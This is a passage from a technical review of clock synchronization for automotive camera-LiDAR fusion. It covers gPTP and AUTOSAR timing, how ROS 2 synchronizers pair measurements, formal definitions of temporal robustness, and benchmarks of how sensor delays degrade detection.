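- *t*₄, when the device receives the response, by its own clock

The link delay is then

*D* = ½ [*r* × (*t*₄ − *t*₁) − (*t*₃ − *t*₂)].

The first difference is the duration of the whole exchange, and the second is the time the neighbour took to respond. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the time for two trips across the link, so the formula halves the result. Each difference uses two readings of the same clock, so the offset between the clocks cancels out.

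The factor *r* is the rate ratio, the frequency of the neighbour's clock divided by the frequency of the device's own clock. The device calculates *r* from two successive responses by dividing the increase in *t*₃ by the increase in *t*₄. If the neighbour's clock advances by 1.0001 s while the device's advances by 1 s, *r* is 1.0001.

Suppose the true link delay is 0.5 µs, the neighbour takes 1,000 µs to respond and the device's clock runs 100 parts per million slow. The exchange lasts 1,001 µs, but the device measures 1,000.9 µs and calculates a link delay of 0.45 µs unless it corrects the measurement with the rate ratio. The same clock error affects measurements of how long a message waits in a switch, by 0.1 µs for a 1 ms wait and 1 µs for a 10 ms wait. Switches therefore pass the accumulated rate ratio along in the Follow_Up message and use it to convert each wait into grandmaster time.

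AUTOSAR also lets engineers replace the repeated link-delay measurement with a preset value, since a car's cables do not change length.

### Steering the local clock

A device that corrected only its offset would start drifting again at once. In the industrial-network simulations that Rodrigues and Lv describe, Sync messages arrive every 125 ms. In that time, two clocks would move 25 µs apart if one ran 100 parts per million fast and the other 100 parts per million slow. The device therefore also has to correct its rate, using a control loop called a servo.

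AUTOSAR's *Specification of Time Synchronization* (2025) sets out one way to do this. The device divides the time that passed on the grandmaster's clock over a measurement interval by the time that passed on its own, and multiplies its later readings by the result. AUTOSAR calculates this ratio from Sync messages, whereas the IEEE standard calculates it from the link-delay exchange. The correction stays accurate only while the device's temperature is steady. The industrial simulations let each clock's rate change by up to 1.35 parts per million every second, which adds about 11 nanoseconds (ns) of error between two Sync messages.

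The device removes any remaining offset in one of two ways. If the offset reaches a configured threshold, the clock jumps to the correct time. Below the threshold, the device runs its clock slightly fast or slow for a set period, at a rate multiplied by

1 + offset / correction period.

For example, to make up 20 µs over one second, the clock runs 20 parts per million fast. Gradual correction keeps time moving forward, but the clock stays slightly wrong until the correction period ends. Setting the threshold to zero makes every correction a jump.

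### Hardware and software timestamps

All these calculations assume that a device stamps a message at the moment it crosses the network port. If software makes the timestamp instead, the message has already waited for the processor to respond, the driver program to run and perhaps other work to finish. These waits vary, and the device cannot separate them from the link delay. A network card with its own clock can stamp the message as it passes. *The TSN Building Blocks in Linux* reports that this can improve accuracy by orders of magnitude. The simulations described above assume hardware timestamps with a resolution of 8 ns.

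Programs usually read the computer's system clock, so a precise clock in the network card is not enough to give them the right time. On Linux, the program ptp4l runs the protocol that synchronizes the card's clock, and phc2sys copies the time from the card to the system clock. NVIDIA's *Time Synchronization between MCU and the SoC Using gPTP* describes an automotive computer that uses both programs, in which the main processor sets its clock from a small safety-oriented processor over gPTP. If phc2sys stopped, the card would stay synchronized while the system clock drifted, and a check of the protocol alone would miss the error.

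Virtual machines add another step between a program and the hardware clock, which introduces an error when the program reads the time. *Clock Synchronization in Virtualized Distributed Real-Time Systems using IEEE 802.1AS and ACRN* (2021) includes this error when it derives a limit on how far apart the clocks can be.

### Required and measured accuracy

IEEE SA's *Implementing Time-Sensitive Networking (TSN) in Automobiles* (2021) gives ±500 ns as the worst-case error for synchronized time in vehicles. AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Time Sensitive Network features* (2024) traces this figure to audio and video networks, where it applies between any two devices up to seven links apart at 100 Mb/s. The AUTOSAR document also states that a car's hardware has to support this accuracy.

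A car at 30 m/s moves 0.015 mm in 500 ns. The 2.2 ms limit from Jellum and colleagues is 4,400 times longer, so combining camera images with LiDAR scans does not require anything close to 500 ns accuracy. Some radar systems do require it, such as those Texas Instruments (2025) describes, in which several radars work together as one large radar. They have to start each scan within nanoseconds of each other, because a mismatch can blur the image.

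Published measurements from automotive hardware are much scarcer than targets. The chipmaker NXP advertises a training session in which AUTOSAR computers with hardware timestamps achieve an accuracy "better than 1 ms". That is 2,000 times looser than the target, though NXP may have meant microseconds. An error of 1 ms, the figure given earlier for the research platform of Marques de Araujo and colleagues, would shift an object's apparent position by only 3 cm at 30 m/s.

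Clock accuracy is awkward to measure. Traditionally, each device emits an electrical pulse at the start of every second, and engineers compare the pulses on an oscilloscope. AUTOSAR considers the extra output pin too costly for production cars and notes that the method can miss errors. If a device's clock is 2 µs late and its pulse circuit fires 2 µs early, the pulses still line up. AUTOSAR suggests two alternatives that measure a device's error over the network, using the device's own time messages or timestamps.

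The rules for using gPTP in cars are still developing. One month after the automotive TSN profile was published, JASPAR (2025), a Japanese automotive industry group, proposed adding a time-synchronization amendment to it. The amendment, IEEE 802.1's *P802.1DGei*, was still a draft project request in July 2026. IEEE 802.1 lists sensor fusion among the uses of synchronized time that motivate the amendment.

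### Failures that a device can detect

If the grandmaster fails or a cable breaks, Sync messages stop arriving, which is the easiest failure to detect. An AUTOSAR device measures the time since its last update and reports a timeout when that time passes a configured limit. Its clock keeps running with the last valid rate correction, so the error starts small. If a change in temperature then shifts the clock's rate by 10 parts per million, the offset grows by 10 µs a second and reaches 2.2 ms in 220 seconds. The car can therefore keep using the timestamps for a while, but the timeout does not indicate how large the error has become.

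In hot standby, two grandmasters run at once in separate time domains, each with its own stream of time messages, and the second sets its clock from the first. Because their clocks already agree, devices can switch to the second without a jump in time. Otherwise, the new grandmaster may show a different time, and its followers have to jump to it. Hot standby works well when the first grandmaster goes silent, but it offers less protection when the first distributes a wrong time, because the second copies the error. Rodrigues and Lv note that the hot-standby amendment does not define when a grandmaster counts as faulty and expects the TSN profile or the application to do so.

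A backward clock step can immediately disrupt tracking. If a clock jumps back by 50 ms between two images taken 40 ms apart, the later image has a timestamp 10 ms before the earlier one, and a tracker that calculates speed from those timestamps gets a negative time interval. Under AUTOSAR, devices check for such steps at every synchronization after the first and report a leap into the past or the future if the correction exceeds a threshold. A threshold of zero switches the check off. The report clears after a set number of normal synchronizations, although data stamped before the step may still be in a buffer.

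The check does not catch a slow error. A grandmaster that runs 100 parts per million fast gains only 12.5 µs between Sync messages 125 ms apart, too little to cross a threshold of, say, 1 ms. A separate AUTOSAR check can flag an excessive difference in rate if engineers have enabled it. An error that all of a car's sensors share does little harm inside that car, but a fast grandmaster still drifts away from any sensor that is not synchronized to it.

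Detecting a clock fault is useful only if the fault is reported to the software that reads the data. Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source software platform for vehicles, requires its time interface to report whether the clock follows an external source, whether it has jumped and whether it always moves forward. The program that runs the synchronization protocol reports its status as synchronized, not synchronized or unstable. A fusion computer needs the same information about each sensor's clock, because its own clock can be working correctly while the LiDAR's is not.

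### Failures that can leave no trace in the clock's status

The link-delay formula halves the round trip, which is right only if both directions take equally long. *Evaluating the Performance of Over-the-Air Time Synchronization for 5G and TSN Integration* (2021) states this assumption explicitly. Let the trip from the grandmaster to the device take *a* and the return trip *b*. The device calculates a delay of (*a* + *b*)/2 when the Sync message actually took *a*, so its clock is behind by

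*a* − (*a* + *b*)/2 = (*a* − *b*)/2,

or half the difference. With 3 µs in one direction and 1 µs in the other, the clock is 1 µs behind. The device cannot detect this from the exchange, because the same four timestamps would result from equal delays and a different clock offset. The rate ratio is normal too, since a constant difference in delay does not change it.

The cable contributes little to this error in a car, because most Automotive Ethernet carries both directions over the same pair of wires. Differences between the sending and receiving circuits still contribute, but engineers who know their size can correct for them. The error can be much larger if the messages cross an ordinary switch that does not measure its own delay. If such a switch always delayed messages by the 18.4 ms from the earlier queueing example, but only in one direction, the clock would be wrong by 9.2 ms. gPTP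 guards against this by checking that two neighbouring devices both run the protocol and have no other kind of device between them.

Whether a sensor outside the time domain can report the problem depends on why it is outside. If the sensor supports gPTP but has received no time since it started, it can report that it has never synchronized. If it does not support gPTP, its clock runs freely and has no reference against which to detect the drift. The 2020 version of the standard also allows several time domains on one network, so two sensors configured for different domains can both report that they are synchronized while their clocks disagree. In the last two cases, only a comparison outside the sensors can reveal the problem.

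Stamping data on arrival instead of at capture causes an error even if every clock is perfect. *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks* (Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) points out that synchronization cannot guarantee aligned data when processing delays before the timestamp vary. In the vehicle data described earlier, that delay reached 30 ms, or 60,000 times the 500 ns target for clocks. The computer that stamps the data cannot detect the error from its clock or the timestamp, because it would need to know how long the sensor held the data before sending them. Engineers can easily make this mistake when they replace a sensor or a driver program, because the new timestamps can be just as regular as the old ones.

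### Protecting the time messages

gPTP also depends on devices being honest. Shahriar and colleagues note that it has no built-in cryptographic authentication, so a receiver cannot verify who sent a time message. A compromised device on the network could supply a false time or delay genuine messages. Researchers have disturbed a shared clock in this general way on a Raspberry Pi testbed, which a later section covers.

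AUTOSAR adds two optional protections to the messages that carry the time. A checksum lets the receiver detect accidental corruption, but AUTOSAR says it is not a security measure. An integrity check value, which the sender calculates with a cryptographic key, lets the receiver verify the sender and the contents. A freshness value helps the receiver reject old messages that someone resends. Receivers that do not support these checks may still use the time without verifying it.

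Neither protection covers the link-delay messages, because AUTOSAR does not support securing them. A device may therefore combine a verified grandmaster time with an unverified link delay. Preset link delays avoid this problem, but the device then no longer measures changes in the link.

Cryptography does not prevent delay either. A genuine message that arrives late still passes every check on its contents. Finkenzeller and colleagues consider malicious delays hard to detect because transmission times in a packet network vary anyway. Extra delay in only one direction produces the half-difference error described above.

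Path-asymmetry analysis can detect such a delay when two separate routes connect the same devices. One device sends a message out by the first route and back by the second, then sends another out by the second and back by the first. It times both loops with its own clock, so an offset between the devices' clocks does not affect the result. If one direction of one route is slower, the two loop times differ. The second route requires extra cable and switch ports, and the method fails if both routes have the same asymmetry, because the differences cancel.

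Redundant time sources can also reveal clock errors. *Time-Sensitive Networking (TSN) for Industrial Automation* notes that the revised IEEE 802.1AS supports redundancy through multiple time domains. A device that receives time from two independent grandmasters can detect when they disagree, though it cannot tell which one is wrong. With three, it can reject the one that differs from the other two. The sources must be independent, so a standby that copies its time from the main grandmaster does not count. They also need separate routes, or one faulty switch could disturb them all.

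AUTOSAR's time validation feature allows a similar comparison after the fact. Devices record the timestamps from their synchronization and link-delay messages and pass them to a separate validation program. Unlike a single device, that program can compare records from both ends of a link. But it still cannot distinguish a constant difference in delay from a clock offset without an independent time reference or a known link delay.

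## How fusion software pairs measurements and how timing errors pass unnoticed

A fusion computer pairs measurements by timestamp alone, so a clock error can change which ones it combines even though the timestamps of the chosen pair still look close. In ROS 2, a synchronizer queues each sensor's messages and passes only matched sets to the fusion program.

### How the ROS 2 synchronizers choose a match

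ROS 2 has several synchronizers, which differ in what they accept as a match. ROS's *Message Filters* describes three for C++. ExactTime accepts only identical timestamps, which works for two results computed from the same image but rarely for two separate sensors. ApproximateEpsilonTime accepts timestamps that differ by no more than a set tolerance. ApproximateTime looks for the closest match and does not need a tolerance, but the Python version, ApproximateTimeSynchronizer, requires one.

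Suppose the camera queue holds images stamped 100 and 133.3 ms when a LiDAR scan stamped 160 ms arrives. ROS's *message_filters::sync::ApproximateTime* explains how ApproximateTime proceeds:

1. It compares the oldest waiting message in each queue and makes the latest of them the pivot, which has to be part of the next set. Here the pivot is the scan.
2. It works forward through the images and calculates the spread of each possible set, which is the difference between the latest and earliest timestamps. The spread is 60 ms with the first image and 26.7 ms with the second.
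3. It waits if a message still to come could make a better set. The next image, stamped 166.7 ms, reduces the spread to 6.7 ms.
4. It passes on the set with the smallest spread and discards everything older in both queues, including the two earlier images.

ApproximateTime uses each message only once. With a 30 Hz camera and a 10 Hz LiDAR, two of every three images go unmatched even when everything works, so unmatched images alone are not a sign of a fault.

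ApproximateTime matches measurements by timestamp, so network jitter does not change which ones it combines, provided that each sensor's messages arrive in order and the queues are long enough. However, ApproximateTime can add a delay of about one message interval while it waits for a possible better match. Engineers can reduce this delay by specifying the minimum interval between a sensor's messages.

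ApproximateTime also has an optional limit on the spread, but the default in ROS's *Program Listing for File approximate_time.hpp* is about 68 years, so in practice there is no limit unless an engineer sets one. If a queue overflows, the synchronizer drops the oldest message in it and restarts the search.

ApproximateEpsilonTime can pair two messages before a closer match arrives. In the ROS tutorial *Approximate Epsilon Time Synchronizer (C++)*, one simulated sensor sends a message every 500 ms and another every 550 ms, and the tolerance is 1 s. In the printed output, the difference between paired timestamps grows from 50 to 350 ms over seven successive pairs. The messages in the sixth pair are 300 ms apart, although a message only 200 ms from one of them arrived shortly afterwards.

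A newer option, LatestTime, runs the fusion program whenever the fastest sensor delivers a message and reuses the latest message from each slower sensor, as ROS's *Namespace message_filters* explains. With a 30 Hz camera and a 10 Hz LiDAR, each scan goes into about three fusions and is 67 ms older in the third than in the first.

The Python synchronizer can also match messages by arrival time, but ROS's *message_filters package* advises against this because the delays are unpredictable. Another setting applies a fixed time offset to each sensor, which can correct a constant, known timing error.

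### A LiDAR clock that is 60 ms ahead

If the camera's clock in the example is correct but the LiDAR's is 60 ms ahead, for one of the reasons in the previous section, the LiDAR actually captured the scan at 100 ms, at the same moment as the first image. The synchronizer discarded that image and paired the scan with the one from 166.7 ms. The software calculates a difference of 6.7 ms, but the true difference is 66.7 ms, enough to displace an object by 2 m at a relative speed of 30 m/s. If images and scans take equally long to arrive, the scan also waits 66.7 ms in the queue for the wrong image.

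Shahriar and colleagues distinguish the reported misalignment, calculated from timestamps, from the true one, calculated from capture times. To see how they are related, write each timestamp as *t* = *u* + *e*, where *u* is the capture time and *e* the timestamp's error. For a camera image C and a LiDAR scan L,

*t*_C − *t*_L = (*u*_C − *u*_L) + (*e*_C − *e*_L).

The true misalignment is therefore the reported misalignment minus the difference between the two errors. In the example, this is 6.7 − (0 − 60) = 66.7 ms. If both clocks were 60 ms ahead, the errors would cancel and the synchronizer would pair the measurements correctly. The error *e* includes both the clock offset and any delay between capture and stamping.

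With a pairing tolerance of τ, the true misalignment of an accepted pair can therefore be as large as

τ + |*e*_C − *e*_L|.

A 50 ms tolerance limits the true misalignment to 50 ms only if both timestamps have the same error. A wrong timestamp can cause a mismatch even when the data are otherwise correct. In an example from Shahriar and colleagues, an attacker causes a scan to be paired with the wrong image by changing only the scan's timestamp, from 163 to 183 ms.

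### What a tighter tolerance catches and what it costs

A 30 Hz camera takes an image every 33.3 ms, so if no images are missing, the closest image is always within 16.7 ms of a LiDAR scan's timestamp. A synchronizer that pairs each scan with the closest image will therefore never reject a scan if its tolerance is 16.7 ms or more, however wrong the LiDAR's clock is.

Some developers set much wider tolerances. The driving software in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022) allows a 100 ms difference between timestamps when it combines the results of three neural networks that process the same image. Each result keeps the original image's timestamp, so correct matches should have identical timestamps. With a 30 Hz camera, a 100 ms tolerance could combine results from images up to three frames apart.

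A tighter tolerance catches some clock errors but misses others. The table below uses a tolerance of 5 ms and assumes that the LiDAR captures a scan at the same moment as every third image. Times are in milliseconds, and the LiDAR captures the scan at 100 ms.

| LiDAR clock ahead by | Closest image | Reported misalignment | True misalignment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0 | 0 | accepted |
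| 10 | 100.0 | 10 | 0 | rejected |
| 30 | 133.3 | 3.3 | 33.3 | accepted |
| 60 | 166.7 | 6.7 | 66.7 | rejected |
| 66.7 | 166.7 | 0 | 66.7 | accepted |
| 100 | 200.0 | 0 | 100 | accepted |

The 5 ms tolerance catches the 60 ms error from the example. But it rejects a perfectly aligned pair when the clock is 10 ms ahead, and accepts a pair misaligned by 100 ms. The reported misalignment shows only how far the clock offset is from the nearest multiple of the camera's 33.3 ms interval. The tolerance therefore accepts any offset within 5 ms of a multiple, which is 30% of all possible offsets.

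Clock drift can therefore look like a fault that fixes itself. If two clocks start in agreement and drift apart by 0.2 ms every second, the worst case for ordinary Ethernet devices, the offset exceeds 5 ms after 25 seconds and pairing stops. About 117 seconds later, the offset comes within 5 ms of 33.3 ms and pairing resumes, but every scan is now matched to an image taken 33.3 ms too late.

A tight tolerance also rejects pairs when the clocks are correct. If the camera and LiDAR run independently, the closest image can be from 0 to 16.7 ms away, and a 5 ms tolerance keeps only about 30% of the scans. In the ROS tutorial, which uses two simulated sensors, reducing the tolerance from 1 s to 5 ms cuts the output from one pair every 0.55 s to one every 5.5 s. When no pair qualifies, the synchronizer does not run the fusion program. Triggering the camera as the LiDAR sweeps past avoids most of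 this loss, because the 1.39 ms difference reported for *4DLidarOpen* is well within a 5 ms tolerance.

A narrow limit can also make messages wait longer for a match. *Work-in-Progress* (2025) tested ApproximateTime with maximum spreads of 10, 30 and 50 ms and found that the wait grew as the limit narrowed. The test deliberately included a programming mistake in which an intermediate program replaced each original timestamp with the time of publication. The effect may therefore be larger or smaller in a system that keeps the original timestamps.

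### Three definitions of temporal robustness

To choose a sensible tolerance, engineers need to know how much misalignment the fusion software can withstand. *Sync or Sink?* (Kuhse, Holscher and colleagues, 2024) proposes three formal definitions of this robustness. Let *f*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) be the fused output from measurements captured at times *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, let *L* measure the difference between two outputs, and let ε be the largest acceptable difference.

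Reference-point-based robustness starts from one ideal capture time, *t*\*. The software is robust if

*L*(*f*(*t*\*, …, *t*\*), *f*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ)) ≤ ε

for every combination of capture times within Δ of *t*\*. Two measurements can therefore be up to 2Δ apart, one early and one late.

Sample-point-based robustness compares the fused output with what the software would have produced from measurements aligned at a moment *t*\*, which can be any time between the earliest and latest capture times rather than a fixed ideal time. The strong version requires the inequality to hold for every such moment, and the weak version for at least one. Both apply to all combinations of measurements whose misalignment is at most Δ.

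Suppose a cyclist crosses the road at 5 m/s, and the software combines an image from 0 ms with a LiDAR scan from 100 ms. The cyclist moves 0.5 m between the two measurements. If the software takes the position from the LiDAR, its output is correct for 100 ms but 0.5 m off for 0 ms. With ε set to 0.3 m, this output meets the weak requirement but not the strong one. If the mismatch makes the software lose the cyclist, the output meets neither requirement, because aligned measurements would have shown a cyclist at every moment in between.

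The definitions compare the software's output with its own output from aligned data, not with what was actually on the road. A detector that never finds cyclists would therefore count as perfectly robust for cyclists.

### Alignment sets

All three definitions treat simultaneous capture as ideal, so they give misleading results for systems that deliberately combine measurements from different times. For example, the first section described a correctly working system that combines one LiDAR scan with two images from a 10 Hz camera. Its misalignment is 50 ms under the reference-point definition, because the images are 100 ms apart and any reference point is at least 50 ms from one of them.

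In 2026, Kuhse and colleagues introduced alignment sets, which let designers specify the intended timing. An alignment set is a list of constraints, each of which specifies when one measurement *s* should occur in relation to others:

*s* ∼ Σ *w*ᵣ · *r* + θ.

Here each *r* is another measurement, *w*ᵣ is its weight and θ is an intended time offset. The misalignment for that constraint is the difference between the actual and intended times:

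*M* = *t*ₛ − Σ *w*ᵣ · *t*ᵣ − θ.

The camera-LiDAR example has two constraints. The second image should come 100 ms after the first (*c*₂ ∼ *c*₁ + 100 ms), and the scan should fall halfway between them (*l* ∼ ½*c*₁ + ½*c*₂). If the camera takes its images at 0 and 101 ms and the LiDAR scans at 50 ms, the misalignments are 1 ms for the second image and −0.5 ms for the scan. Kuhse and colleagues define the misalignment of the whole set as the largest absolute value, which is 1 ms here and would be zero in a perfectly working system.

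These constraints are relative, because they only compare measurements with each other. Designers can instead anchor each measurement to a fixed time, for example when the fused result has to describe a particular moment. If all three measurements come 100 ms late, the relative constraints show no misalignment, while the anchored ones show 100 ms. If jitter makes each measurement up to 10 ms early or late, the anchored constraints show at most 10 ms of misalignment, but the relative ones can show 20 ms because two measurements can err in opposite directions.

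Kuhse and colleagues prove that alignment sets can express all three 2024 definitions. Their general robustness condition requires the fusion error to stay within ε whenever the capture times are misaligned by at most Δ.

### Testing the definitions on camera and LiDAR data

Kuhse and colleagues tested alignment sets on recordings from 155 drives in the KITTI dataset, using fusion software based on Autoware. One neural network draws boxes around objects in two camera images, and the software averages the matching boxes. Another network draws three-dimensional boxes around objects in the LiDAR scan. The software projects these boxes onto the image and keeps only those that match a camera box.

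KITTI contains a measurement every 100 ms, so the researchers used images 200 ms apart with the scan halfway between. For each definition and each misalignment limit from 100 to 600 ms, they tested 77,500 combinations of capture times. They compared each result with the output from correctly timed data, using position error and the F1 score. Position error is the distance between an object's two detected positions. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and equals 1 when both outputs contain the same objects.

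With perfectly timed data, the reference-point definition gave a misalignment of 100 ms. In the tests, a 100 ms limit corresponded to an average position error of 0.27 m and a maximum of 3.5 m, so anyone using the definition would expect these errors in a system that has none. The misalignment was also 100 ms when the alignment set was written for the wrong arrangement, in which the scan is taken at the same time as the second image.

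The next table shows the results when each measurement can be up to 100 ms early or late and the scan belongs halfway between the images.

| Definition | Misalignment (ms) | Mean position error (m) | Largest position error (m) | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference point | 200 | 0.36 | 4.5 | 0.764 |
| Anchored, scan halfway | 100 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 0.823 |
| Relative, scan halfway | 200 | 0.35 | 3.9 | 0.785 |
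| Anchored, scan with second image | 200 | 0.34 | 3.5 | 0.783 |
| Relative, scan with second image | 300 | 0.38 | 5.3 | 0.758 |

All five rows describe the same system with the same jitter, but the average position error is 40% higher under the reference-point definition than under the matching anchored set. Engineers who use a definition that overstates the misalignment will assume too large an error.

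For the matching anchored set, the average position error rose from 0.25 m at a limit of 100 ms to 0.37 m at 300 ms, then hardly changed up to 600 ms. The F1 score kept falling, from 0.823 to 0.701. The position error probably levelled off because it covers only objects found in both outputs, so an object that disappears no longer adds to the average.

The researchers also simulated timing errors over an 8.5-minute drive, using interpolated data to vary capture times in 5 ms steps. With jitter of up to 25 ms, the matching anchored set gave an average position error of 0.12 m. When they added drift by shifting all later measurements another 10 ms every 30 seconds, the error rose to 0.67 m because the measurements moved further and further from their intended times. The matching relative set gave 0.41 m in both cases. The drift affected every sensor equally, so the test did not cover clocks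 that drift apart, the error that makes a synchronizer choose the wrong pair.

Misalignment alone was a weak predictor of the error in any single fusion. With jitter but no drift, the strongest correlation between misalignment and position error was 0.39, so misalignment explained at most about 15% of the variation in that error. This is unsurprising, since the same timing error displaces a fast car much further than a slow one.

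### What a guarantee rests on when a neural network does the fusion

The robustness condition covers every possible combination of capture times within the limit. Engineers could prove that it holds for simple software. For example, if the software only copied object positions from the LiDAR, a timing error τ could displace an object moving at speed *v* by at most *v* × τ. There is no such simple formula for a neural network, because a small change in its input can make an object disappear from the output. Kuhse and colleagues treat the fusion software as a black box and estimate its errors from tests.

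Their results show how such tests can miss the worst case. For the relative set with the scan halfway, the largest position error was 4.75 m at a limit of 100 ms but only 3.88 m at 200 ms. Every combination allowed at 100 ms is also allowed at 200 ms, so the true maximum at 200 ms must be at least 4.75 m, and the 200 ms test missed the combinations that produce it. The F1 score was occasionally zero even at low misalignment, so the researchers did not report its worst value.

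Engineers can still use a finite test to bound how often large errors occur. If none of 77,500 independent tests exceeds an error limit, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one fusion in 26,000 will exceed it. At ten fusions a second, that still allows one large error every 43 minutes. The evidence from KITTI is weaker because the 77,500 combinations come from only 155 drives, so many of them show the same scenes. The estimate also applies only to similar driving conditions and to the networks tested, so engineers would have to repeat the tests after retraining a network.

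Any such limit applies to true misalignment, which the synchronizer cannot measure. Suppose tests show that up to 50 ms of true misalignment between an image and a scan is acceptable. With a pairing tolerance of 20 ms, the errors in the two timestamps must differ by no more than 30 ms to stay within this limit. The LiDAR clock that is 60 ms ahead breaks this condition, yet its pairs have a reported misalignment of only 6.7 ms.

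## What happens to detection and tracking when one sensor lags another

When a LiDAR scan is 100 ms or more older than the camera image, most tested fusion models miss cars or put them in the wrong place. An image that lags the scan by the same amount often does much less harm. Researchers usually measure this with synchronized recordings. They replace one sensor's measurement with an older one, run a model trained only on synchronized data, and compare its boxes with the objects' labeled positions.

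An old LiDAR scan is both misaligned with the camera image and out of date, and either problem can lower the score. Few tests separate the two effects. The difference matters because software can compensate for a known delay by predicting where detected objects have moved, but it cannot do this for an object that the detector missed.

### Benchmarks from 2022 to 2024

Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, simulated a sensor that gets stuck and repeats its previous frame. They varied the share of stuck frames from 10% to 90% and found that accuracy fell roughly in proportion, so they used 50% for the benchmark. On nuScenes, the camera-LiDAR detector TransFusion scored 66.9 mAP (out of 100) with working sensors, 33.4 with half the LiDAR frames stuck, and 65.9 with half the camera frames stuck.

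CenterPoint, a detector that uses only LiDAR, fell from 56.8 to 26.1 in the same test. Yu and colleagues left the labels unchanged when a sensor got stuck, because the real objects keep moving, so detections from old data were scored against the objects' current positions. Staleness alone explains CenterPoint's loss, since it has no second sensor that the LiDAR data could be misaligned with.

Finkenzeller and colleagues describe two further benchmark studies from 2023. One repeated the previous measurement on three datasets, and the other delayed the camera or LiDAR by 0.1 to 0.5 seconds in two tracking systems. Both studies concluded that fusion is vulnerable to timing errors, but neither examined the reasons in detail. In 2024, Kuhse and colleagues tested one fusion method alongside their formal definitions of robustness. The method withstood misaligned images moderately well but was especially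 sensitive to misaligned LiDAR data.

### Four fusion algorithms in four traffic scenes

Finkenzeller and colleagues chose four algorithms that combine camera and LiDAR data at different points:

- VirConv-L (2023) uses early fusion, which combines the raw sensor data.
- EPNet (2020) uses deep fusion, which first extracts features from each sensor's data (numerical descriptions of what it contains) and then combines those.
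- CLOCs (2020) uses late fusion, in which each sensor's data yields its own list of possible objects and the software combines the lists.
- Frustum ConvNet (2019) uses multi-stage fusion. It finds objects in the image first and then examines only the LiDAR points in those regions.

All four models were the published versions, trained on KITTI data, and the test scenes also came from KITTI. The original recordings run at 10 Hz, but labels for consecutive frames were available only at 5 Hz, so the shortest testable delay was 200 ms.

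In the urban scene, the car follows a line of traffic at about 50 km/h while other vehicles approach in the next lane. In the left-turn scene, it takes a long bend at about 30 km/h past parked cars, and nothing else moves. In the highway scene, the lane ahead is empty and there are a few oncoming cars, all travelling at about 100 km/h. In the residential scene, the car makes a tight right turn and then passes parked cars on a narrow street at under 30 km/h.

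To compare how much the scenes change, Finkenzeller and colleagues measured how far each object's box moves in the image from one frame to the next. For *M* objects, the score is

*d* = (1/*M*) × Σ (|Δ*x*| + |Δ*y*|),

where Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the horizontal and vertical movements of a box's center in pixels. By this measure, the urban and left-turn scenes have more motion than the other two.

The first table shows recall, the share of real cars that each algorithm found, when one sensor was 200 ms late. A predicted box counted as a correct detection only if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box exceeded 0.5.

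| Algorithm | Late sensor | Urban | Left turn | Highway | Residential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirConv-L (early) | none | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| | camera | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| | LiDAR | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| EPNet (deep) | none | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| | camera | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| | LiDAR | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| CLOCs (late) | none | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
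| | camera | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| | LiDAR | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Frustum ConvNet (multi-stage) | none | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| | camera | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| | LiDAR | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The second table shows the average recall over the four scenes for every delay they tested.

| Algorithm | Late sensor | 0 ms | 200 ms | 400 ms | 800 ms | 1,600 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
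| VirConv-L | camera | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| VirConv-L | LiDAR | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| EPNet | camera | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| EPNet | LiDAR | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| CLOCs | camera | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| CLOCs | LiDAR | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Frustum ConvNet | camera | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Frustum ConvNet | LiDAR | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

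Algorithms that collapse do so within the first 200 ms of delay, and longer delays make little further difference. A late image ruins the performance of both CLOCs and Frustum ConvNet. Frustum ConvNet uses the old image to select LiDAR points, so it examines places that the cars have already left. In CLOCs, the possible cars from the old image no longer line up with those from the LiDAR. Finkenzeller and colleagues point out that neither algorithm can recover during fusion, because it no longer has access to the raw data.

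A longer delay sometimes gives higher recall. EPNet's recall on the highway was 0.55 with the camera 400 ms late but 0.79 with it 1,600 ms late. After 1,600 ms, another car may have reached the place where the old image shows one, so both sensors show a car there, and recall does not depend on whether it is the same car.

The researchers expected larger losses in the scenes with more motion but did not find them, and suggest that the four scenes may be too similar. The motion measure may also be a poor guide because it counts movement across the image. On the highway, a distant oncoming car hardly moves in the image but comes 11 m closer in 200 ms, which displaces its three-dimensional box. The highway scene also has only about 30 frames, so a few cars can determine its result.

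### Losses from a delay of one frame

Shahriar and colleagues tested two detectors with delays of one to five frames. MVXNet ran on KITTI, and BEVFusion, which merges the sensors' features in a map seen from above, ran on nuScenes. The table shows the mAP for each object class when only the LiDAR data is one frame late.

| Detector | Class | No delay | LiDAR one frame late | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
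| MVXNet (KITTI) | car | 84.1 | 9.7 | 88% |
| | pedestrian | 87.6 | 34.2 | 61% |
| | cyclist | 73.2 | 32.9 | 55% |
| BEVFusion (nuScenes) | car | 88.8 | 30.5 | 66% |
| | pedestrian | 88.1 | 57.2 | 35% |
| | motorcycle | 75.9 | 46.6 | 39% |

Camera delays of up to five frames had almost no effect on MVXNet. BEVFusion's score for cars fell by 7.4% when the camera was one frame late and stayed about the same at longer delays.

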